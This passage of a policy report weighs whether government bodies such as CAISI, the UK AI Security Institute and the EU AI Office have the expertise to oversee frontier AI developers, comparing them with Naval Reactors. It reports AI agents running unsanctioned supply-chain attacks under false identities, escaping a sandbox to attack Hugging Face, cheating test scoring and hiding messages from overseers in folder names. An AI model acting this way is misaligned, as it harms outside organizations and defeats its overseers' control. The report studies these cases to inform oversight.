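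A narrow mission, steady funding and long terms of office look helpful because they give people time to learn and a reason to stay. But the shuttle had accidents despite its narrow mission, and SUBSAFE has survived large swings in the Navy's shipbuilding budget. Being the sole buyer looks less important. The government was the sole buyer in two of the cases with good results, but also in three with bad ones, and Crew Dragon succeeded without that condition. NASA could rely partly on competition for Crew Dragon, which gave it another way to refuse.

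The cases can't show whether secrecy helps, whether an agency needs a founder like Rickover, how many experts it needs, or whether those experts must be government employees. They also provide no evidence that reactor expertise keeps construction costs down. The argument for directing a contractor's design is weaker than the argument for being able to judge it, because NASA certified Dragon without designing it, and Naval Reactors has never tried working without control over design.

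## What public bodies know about frontier AI today

NASA could refuse to bring its astronauts home in Boeing's capsule because it was the customer. Governments are rarely in that position with frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability then available. Investors and paying users finance most of the work of OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals, while governments mostly regulate these companies or test their models. In 2025 the US Defense Department did sign contracts worth up to $200 million each with four developers, but it was paying to use models and get help applying them, not for a new model built to its specification.

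A government that only tests a model lacks most of the powers Naval Reactors has when it buys a valve. It doesn't write the requirements or station inspectors at the company, and it can't withhold payment if the model is bad. It sees only what a law entitles it to see or what the company agrees to show it.

### What the three main bodies have to work with

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, November 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that CAISI had recently been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most writing about it uses the older name. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organization inside the science and technology ministry. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the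 AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

| | CAISI (US) | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Few; number unclear | Over 100 in 2025 | Unclear; about 125 staff of all kinds in 2025 |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million | Unclear |
| Pay limits | Just under $200,000 for most federal staff | Advertised up to £145,000 in 2025 | EU civil service scales |
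| Computing power | Unclear | Priority use of national supercomputers | Unclear |
| Access before release | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | Mainly documents |
| Weights and training records | No right to demand them | No right to demand them | Can demand documents and deeper technical access |
| Power to block a model | None | None | Can order its restriction or withdrawal |

An "unclear" entry does not mean the body is hiding the figure. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves.

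ABC News reported that CAISI's $10 million budget is about one-eighth of what its UK counterpart gets, which puts the British budget at roughly $80 million. That is close to the $71.8 million that the Energy Department requested for its own employees at Naval Reactors in 2027. CAISI's budget is about a seventh of the Naval Reactors request, and it has to cover work on many companies' models, which change every few months.

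Pay is a harder problem for these bodies than it was for the agencies the Bureau of the Budget studied in 1962. AI developers can pay a leading researcher several times the top salaries in the table, often with shares as well. No AI agency has a supply of recruits like the young officers who join Naval Reactors.

AISI reported in 2026 that standard tests cap how much computing power an AI agent may use, and that raising the cap changes the measured capability. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.) An evaluator with too little computing power could therefore test a dangerous model in good faith and conclude that it was harmless.

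Public bodies in the United States and Britain get access to models before release through agreements with developers. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that prefers such agreements to compulsion, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had made models available to CAISI for testing since 2024. CPO Magazine quoted an executive at a security company who said that CAISI also had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. AISI describes its own work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Under these agreements, officials have tested models that no law entitled them to see, but an evaluator that embarrasses a company risks losing access to its next model.

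The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand a developer's technical documents, including information about training. If those don't settle a question, it can evaluate the model itself and request access to it, including its source code. The Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Before a model's release, the office relies more on what developers report. Several large developers, though not Meta, signed a code of practice in 2025 that commits them to sending the office a safety report by the time the model goes on the market.

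The office still needs people who can read such a report critically. In 2025 the Commission looked for contractors to help it assess the risks of these models, at a cost of about €9 million. It can also call on a panel of independent scientists.

CAISI's main difficulty in 2026 was a lack of continuity. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor resigned in July after three months, and that the head of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became acting director. The center also stopped publishing its test results, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear the White House could alter or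 mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Because its leaders keep changing, CAISI lacks the continuity that a long-serving director gives Naval Reactors.

### The National Security Agency and the covered-model framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that moved the central role in reviewing new models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks. The order told officials to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities, such as breaking into computer networks without human help. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, explains that the NSA's director decides whether a model scores high enough to count as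 a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".

According to another law firm's account (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to lead the design of the framework together, and had only to consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. The government gave its existing AI testers a secondary role and an agency with deep knowledge of hacking a leading one. That makes sense for cyberattacks but less sense for other dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because the classified test measures only cyber abilities.

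The framework is formally voluntary. *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, in National Law Review, notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Just Security argued that the president could not have required a license without a law authorizing it.

Officials have nonetheless restricted models in practice. In June the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban that the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Later that month OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI complied but said this should not become the norm. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had really created an involuntary approval system. The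 left-leaning Center for American Progress agreed in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, though the two organizations often disagree about regulation.

Outsiders can't tell how much technical judgment went into these decisions. The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found no change in September. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked among other things whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter a great deal to AISI, which depends on American developers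 for access. OpenAI has since confirmed that AISI tested a pre-release version of its newer model GPT-6.2 Astra, so the framework has evidently not stopped such sharing altogether.

The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile government could learn what American officials fear most. But the government could still be open about the process. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggested keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a rough measure, such as the computing power used in training, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

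### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra is the best public example of what a government evaluator can find. AISI got access to the model before OpenAI released it in September 2026, and tested whether it would attack computers it had no permission to access when asked only to complete a cybersecurity exercise.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains why its staff asked this. In several recent incidents, AI agents had broken out of such exercises and attacked real organizations. Some had used supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker puts harmful code into software that the target will later install.

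To repeat the situation safely, AISI used a tool called Petri, in which other language models simulate the computers, websites and people that the tested model encounters. Astra could email a software developer or submit code to a project, and another model would produce a plausible response, so nothing Astra did reached the real world. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block this kind of activity, to see what the model would try if nothing stopped it.

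GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of the UK AISI's simulations. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI gave it fewer tests. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a typical attack, in which Astra chose an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it and invented people to submit it. Sometimes Astra first submitted harmless improvements to build trust, or posted supportive comments under other false names. It sometimes argued back when a simulated reviewer correctly objected that the code was unsafe.

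AISI tested whether the attacks happened because the original instructions had not clearly ruled out these targets. It took the 10 scenarios most likely to produce an attack and told the model that anything not on a list was out of bounds. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (about 8%). Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain most, but not all, of the attacks in those scenarios. With only 49 runs, the true rate under the clearer instructions could plausibly be from about 2% to 20%.

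Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as permission, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. In an office, a person would usually have answered and might have said no. The test therefore shows how Astra behaves without human supervision.

AISI regarded the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results. A model that detects a test might attack because nobody can get hurt, or hold back because it is being watched, so the results could overstate or understate how often it would attack outside a simulation. AISI concluded only that it was "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" there. The 29.2% figure also doesn't estimate how often the public version would do this, because the classifiers were switched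 off during the test.

The finding is still useful despite these limits, because the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol used the same kind of test and showed a large gap. OpenAI already knew that its agents could behave this way, so the finding is weaker evidence of AISI's expertise than it would be if OpenAI had missed the problem. In July, some of OpenAI's agents had broken out of one of its own tests and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. AISI measured how common the behavior was in a new model and found that clearer instructions did not fully stop it.

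### How much each body knows

AISI can check a developer's claims, and in some areas it can also find what the developer left out. An official who only read the developer's reports could not do this work. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations, so a developer's test scores could be too high. Earlier that year, it built an automated method for getting past the strongest safeguards on AI models. Its staff have also attacked the systems that some developers use to monitor their own models internally, to see what those systems would miss.

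But AISI seems to learn where to look for new problems mainly from incidents. In the summer of 2026 it disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations, behavior it called new. It later studied why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had done this, and tightened the security of its tests. The Astra evaluation drew on that experience and on other incidents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI considers it an open question how to spot failures that no earlier model has shown. Naval Reactors also learns from past accidents, but a new AI model may differ more from its predecessor than a new reactor does.

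Test results published on December 1 show how quickly an evaluator's knowledge can go out of date. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses, with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The designers had not deliberately planted any way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that both Astra models broke into the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Astra models had found weaknesses that the designers did not know about.

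TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a Turkish report, said GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used $50 of computing. AISI had planned to use the network for several months, and its head, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had expected this series of tests to last much longer. Designing a test hard enough to be useful takes skilled people, and this was evidently the expensive part. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the simulation did not show whether they could evade a capable security team, so the result doesn't mean that they could break into any company.

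In October AISI published its view of the safety practices that developers most urgently need. A customer that directed the design would turn this kind of advice into requirements, but AISI does not direct any developer's design, and developers can ignore its advice.

CAISI can check claims, at least about what models can do. In July 2026, it and AISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models in cyber ability. There is less evidence that CAISI can find what a developer left out. Its staff may be able to, but CAISI has stopped publishing reports, so outsiders can't judge the quality of its recent work.

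The EU AI Office has the strongest legal right to the records it would need to find omissions. It does not appear to have published any test comparable to AISI's, so there is no public evidence that its own staff can do more than check claims. They could learn to use the office's powers with experience, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reviewers did, but legal access to source code does not give them the expertise to understand it.

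The NSA has long employed experts who break into networks and defend them, so it may well notice cyber dangers in an AI model that the developer overlooked. Nothing public shows whether it has done so, or whether it understands how these models are trained.

Officials in Washington outside CAISI have slowed the release of models, but CAISI is the body with a public record of testing them. As at the nuclear weapons sites, this division of roles can leave experts unsure who will act on their warnings. It can also leave officials unsure whether the evidence justifies restricting a model.

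### Proposals to strengthen them

In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorize money for it. Roll Call reported the vote in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A permanent legal basis would make it harder for a later administration to abolish the center, but would not by itself bring in experienced staff. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. A company might want this because a respected government test reassures its customers, or because it prefers one familiar evaluator to fifty state regulators, but neither motive makes the advice wrong.

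Another proposal would bring in experts who are not government employees. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists paper by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

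This resembles the Aerospace Corporation's role in Air Force launches. It could supply experts sooner than the civil service can hire them, though officials would still have to understand the experts' reports. Liu concedes that another reviewer would add time and cost but thinks both would be manageable.

Congress may go further. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the changes under discussion include a new version of the FRONTIER Act, which would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte, who co-wrote the original bill, has not yet agreed to the changes. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. More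 than two dozen House members have also formed a caucus that plans to assess serious AI incidents for Congress, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies.

None of these proposals would work well if the reviewers ran out of time. The executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model but, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), no authority to approve or block the launch. The company can launch the model after that even if the evaluators haven't finished.

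Suppose an evaluator has one team, which needs 20 days to test a model properly. If models arrive a month apart, the team finishes each one about 10 days before the next arrives. If three companies submit models on the same day, then by day 30 the team has finished the first, is halfway through the second, and has not started the third. A developer that wanted less scrutiny could submit its model when the team is already busy.

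The alternative is to delay a model's release until the evaluator has finished, just as a new naval reactor cannot start without the director's permission. That would protect the public from risks a slow evaluator had not yet found, but it would also let an understaffed office hold up useful products for months, including tools that defend networks against attack. It would probably require a new law. Hiring a second and third team would shorten the delay under either rule, but a center with $10 million a year would have to compete with the developers for the same few people.

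## Whether a public body could know enough to oversee frontier AI developers

A larger budget would let CAISI hire more people, but how many it needs depends on what they have to do. A public body might check a developer's claim that a model is safe, look for a hazard the developer has not reported, or direct the development of AI. These jobs correspond to the three levels of buyer knowledge. Naval Reactors does all three with the same few hundred people, but a body that oversees AI might be able to do only one or two.

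### Checking a safety claim

Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against the people who built them. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators should try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by developers, because they cannot test vague ones.

Suppose a developer says its monitoring software catches 99% of a model's attempts to switch off its own activity logs, based on a test in which it caught 990 of 1,000 staged attempts. A statistician could confirm that this result supports a true rate of between about 98% and 99.5%. If the model makes one such attempt in every 10,000 tasks, and the company runs 10 million tasks a month, the software will miss about 10 attempts a month. An AI specialist would also ask what the model could do during those 10 tasks, and whether the staged attempts were as hard to detect as real ones would be.

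To know enough for this job, a public body would need a few people who have run similar tests, and they would need the raw results and time to work on the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in this way. For a 2025 review, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed whether a 2026 report gave adequate evidence for its main claims. Much of that evidence, including a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models, was not public.

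Several Naval Reactors practices would carry over easily, because they depend more on discipline than on reactor physics. A developer could write its safety case without asking officials beforehand what they would accept, record every internal objection, and explain why it overruled each one. A named official would have to approve the case and could ask other specialists to agree. Asking a second laboratory to repeat a calculation would be harder to copy, because the best-qualified second laboratory is usually a competitor. A second evaluator could repeat the calculation instead.

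### Finding what the developer has not reported

An evaluator looking for omissions can't say in advance which records matter. Naval Reactors gives its specialists overlapping responsibilities, sends inspectors to shipyards unannounced, and makes crews report any departure from expected performance. An AI evaluator would need similar practices. If a company reported that its model had failed to design a dangerous virus, a software engineer might accept the result, but a biologist might ask why the testers had not connected the model to the design software that customers use.

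Conversations with employees help evaluators too. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also wanted evaluators to be able to read the company's internal chat.

A public body could copy these practices if a law or contract let its staff into the company. But naval engineers know what to worry about from decades of incidents on similar reactors. The public body's staff would lack that history and would have to learn the risks by watching models in training, so they would need to be at the company for years.

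### Directing a public project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the US government took direct control of building AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas, without taking a position on whether it should. The project it describes would have a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. Staff would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. Engineers could object anonymously through a representative, and the people who estimated the risks would be separate from those who managed them.

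A board could settle the largest questions but probably not daily ones. If private laboratories did the work as contractors, as they do for Naval Reactors, the government would also need a technical headquarters. At Naval Reactors' ratio of one official to nine laboratory employees, a project with 5,000 contractor employees would need about 560 officials. They would write the requirements, approve training plans and decide which tests a model must pass. The Army left too much of this kind of work to Boeing in its Future Combat Systems program.

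The government could fairly easily own the models and copy the fixed-fee contracts used for Naval Reactors' laboratories. But if AI developers kept their commercial customers, the government would have less power than Naval Reactors because it would not be the only buyer. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to force companies to take government contracts, but that the feasibility of such measures is disputed.

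Finding officials able to direct the work would be harder. Most people who have trained a frontier model work for the companies that would become contractors. The government could run a small laboratory to train less powerful models, much as von Braun's engineers kept their "dirty hands". But even good engineers would struggle to write some requirements. Naval Reactors can specify how much shock a valve must survive, but nobody yet knows how to write an equally testable requirement that a model never deceive its operators.

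### What 252 specialists would cost

Suppose a government wants to check the claims of six frontier developers and look for omissions. It divides the work into eight fields: training methods, the inner workings of models, capability tests, monitoring, computer security, biology, data centers and incident investigation. It hires four specialists in each field for each developer, so that two can do the work, one can challenge it and one can be away learning something new. That makes 6 × 8 × 4 = 192 people. Ten resident staff at each developer bring the total to 252.

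If each person costs $1 million a year, the whole staff costs $252 million. That would be about 0.035% of the $725 billion that four companies planned to invest in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the four companies are not the same as the six developers, and much of their investment serves ordinary customers.

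| Assumptions | Staff | Yearly cost | Share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six developers, $1 million per person | 252 | $252 million | 0.035% |
| The same staff at Naval Reactors' average of $243,000 | 252 | $61 million | 0.008% |
| Each specialist covers two developers, $1 million per person | 156 | $156 million | 0.022% |
| Ten developers, $3 million per person | 420 | $1.26 billion | 0.17% |

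The $3 million is a guess at what it might take to compete for leading researchers, and none of these figures includes computing power. The cost is still small for the industry. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, a combined average of at least $400 million a year.

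Money is still the first obstacle for CAISI, because $252 million is 25 times its budget. If Congress provided the money, the next obstacle would be pay law, which limits most federal employees to less than a fifth of $1 million. Congress could make an exception or have the specialists hired through a federally funded research and development center, whose employees are not on the federal pay scale.

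Recruitment would be difficult at any salary. If staff stayed three years on average, the body would have to replace 84 of them every year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a film's claim that fewer than 200 people work specifically on AI safety. That is probably too low, since AISI alone had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, but 252 people would still be a large share of the field. Naval Reactors trains people for five years before giving them a permanent job, but at that rate of turnover most of this body's staff would leave before finishing the training. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build such expertise before they know whether they will need it, because building it takes so long.

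In Britain, the main obstacle is access. As long as AISI depends on developers' consent, hiring another hundred experts might not give it much more information to examine. The EU AI Office is more likely to lack people who can understand the records it demands.

### What happened to the embedded-evaluator pledges

In the autumn of 2026, two AI developers promised evaluators access without a law requiring it. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models, staff and records. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised evaluators "employee-like access" too.

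Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to have full editorial control over their own publications. They also said developers should not own the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

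On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that the team's six members had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to these in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

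OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it fired three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

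| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which employees they may talk to |
| METR | Bad behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets priorities within an agreed scope |
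| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behavior | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

This is less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will take no payment, will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a stranger restriction on Apollo, which can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

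Mowshowitz welcomed the program because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but concluded that it did not fulfill Altman's pledge. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses Apollo's right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work, which an ordinary testing contract might not include.

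METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to a Naval Reactors field office, but a field office has more power because its staff can stop unsafe work and the shipyard does not choose them. The difference in size also matters. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, a security executive, said that six people could not audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time just keeping up. In the example of 252 specialists, each developer would have 42, seven times as many.

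### Objections to matching the developers' knowledge

AI changes so quickly that officials' knowledge may be out of date before they can use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. It says each finding should state its assumptions and lapse when one of them stops being true. Resident staff would help, because they would see changes as the company made them. But Naval Reactors can spend years training engineers because the reactors they study will still be in service when the training ends. An AI body would instead have to hire people who already know the work, and send them back to research often.

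The science of frontier AI is also immature. A buyer can succeed in a young field, as Rickover did when he started his program less than ten years after the first nuclear reactor was built. But his engineers could calculate much of a reactor's behavior from physics, and no comparable theory predicts what a new AI model will do. Officials can refuse to go ahead without proof of safety, as NASA did with Starliner, but NASA had another spacecraft available. If no developer can supply the proof, the government must either stop every new model or accept a risk that nobody can measure well. This is the most serious of the objections, because hiring better officials would not resolve it.

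Developers also have secrets to protect. Anthropic lets the evaluator METR see a great deal but withholds the architecture of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic generally tries to share such details after an internal review if the need is strong enough. Naval Reactors avoids most of this problem because its laboratories belong to the government and work for nobody else. Public employees who could not work for a rival would address part of Anthropic's concern. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and possible buyers under strict conditions.

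Those employees could later take jobs with a developer. A waiting period would reduce the danger, and OpenAI's arrangements for its assessors include one. But a specialist who can't work in the industry for a year or two after leaving will want more pay or a very interesting job. Some movement between developers and the public body is also useful, because people who have recently trained models know where problems are likely to be.

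A reviewer can become too friendly with the company it reviews, or depend on it for money. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide. Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but the offer shows how much a developer might offer a reviewer. A public body could choose and pay the evaluators itself, and move resident staff between companies every few years. It would still need protection from its own government, since officials who want a national champion may not welcome bad news about that company.

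### Hazards the developer does not understand

An expert who knows everything the developer knows will still miss a danger the developer has not understood. An example of such a danger came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI said it had been testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model used only internally, could attack computer systems. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. The agents got out of the sandbox and attacked both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face.

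Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* describes how many of the agents decided that their test tasks were impossible and tried to cheat the automatic scoring. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but they left messages for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software. When OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, the agents began hiding messages in its folder names. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the activity aimed at Hugging Face.

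Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents had reached the internet. The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In early July the agents' activity caused Artifactory to fail. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that the leaders who dealt with that failure did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating.

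The two problems at OpenAI resemble the stuck valve on one ship and the worn valve on another. Nobody at the company connected the two in time. An evaluator who received every incident report might have done so without a theory of why agents cooperate, though that is easy to think in hindsight. OpenAI had required the agents to stay off the internet, and in May they broke that requirement. An office that took its requirements literally, as Naval Reactors does, would have had grounds to stop the tests until someone could explain what had happened. OpenAI also found that the guardrails on its commercial products would have identified the attack as unsafe, so part of the failure was not using protection it already had.

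No one understood other parts of the incident. Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated it for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later said that the field lacked good ways to understand or oversee what many agents were doing together. Even a public body that knew as much as OpenAI would need its own researchers to study such behavior, and the power to limit a test while they did.

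A public body might also learn about past incidents through the courts. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That is an allegation, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records it would not show an evaluator it works with voluntarily.

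### Using AI to review AI

The investigators also had more to read than they could get through themselves. At one message a minute for eight hours a day, three people would need about 49 working days to read 70,000 messages. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and Greenblatt wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

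An AI reviewer can be useful even if it is unreliable. Suppose 100 of the 70,000 messages are important, and the AI catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It passes on about 1,480 messages, which a person could read in just over three days. That person would not see the 20 important messages the AI missed, or know how many there were. They could estimate the number by reading a random sample of the rejected messages, or by planting fake important messages and counting how many the AI found.

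A government that used a developer's own model to help review that developer would depend on the company it was reviewing, and the model might be worst at recognizing behavior it shared with the systems under review. The government should at least use a model from another company as well. AI review could make a small staff much more productive, but the staff would still have to know what to ask and when to doubt the answer.

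### Who should employ the experts

Civil servants can hold official authority and have no other client. But federal pay makes them hard to recruit in the United States, and a change of government can remove their leaders. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied how seven US programs enforce security rules in industries such as nuclear power and health care. It found that programs worked less well when the organization in charge, its requirements, its checks or its penalties were weak. The study covered security against theft and misuse, but the finding would probably apply to safety too.

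A federally funded center could pay its staff more than a government agency can and keep them longer, as the Aerospace Corporation does with its experts on rocket launches. It could examine the models, and a small group of officials who understood its advice could decide how to respond to its findings.

Private auditors could grow faster than either. Brundage and colleagues want them to examine whole companies, including models that a developer uses only internally. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and at the next, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Several contributors work for organizations that do this kind of evaluation, so they have an interest in its growth, but they acknowledge that the top two levels are not yet technically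 or organizationally possible.

They also want a body to supervise the auditors, using standards that the government approves. That body would need enough experts to recognize a bad audit, and someone must also act on what a sound audit finds. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei called in June 2026 for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models.

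| Route | What it could do best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Civil servants | Set requirements and refuse a model | Low pay, changing leaders |
| Federally funded center | Keep experts for many years | Officials must understand its advice |
| Private auditors | Check claims at many companies | The company may choose and pay them |
| Embedded evaluators | Find omissions from inside | The company sets the terms |
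| AI-assisted review | Search large amounts of material | Errors that nobody may notice |
| Public project with contractors | Direct development | Few officials know how; commercial rivals may continue |

A government could combine several approaches. It could pay a center to place resident evaluators inside each developer, use AI to search the records, and reserve the power to stop a model for a few well-informed officials. Such a system could probably check most specific claims today. It could find some omissions if the law gave it access, and it would be weakest at judging dangers that the developers can't explain. The case for having the government direct a developer's design is much less convincing, because the government would have to draw most of the experts it needs from its contractors.

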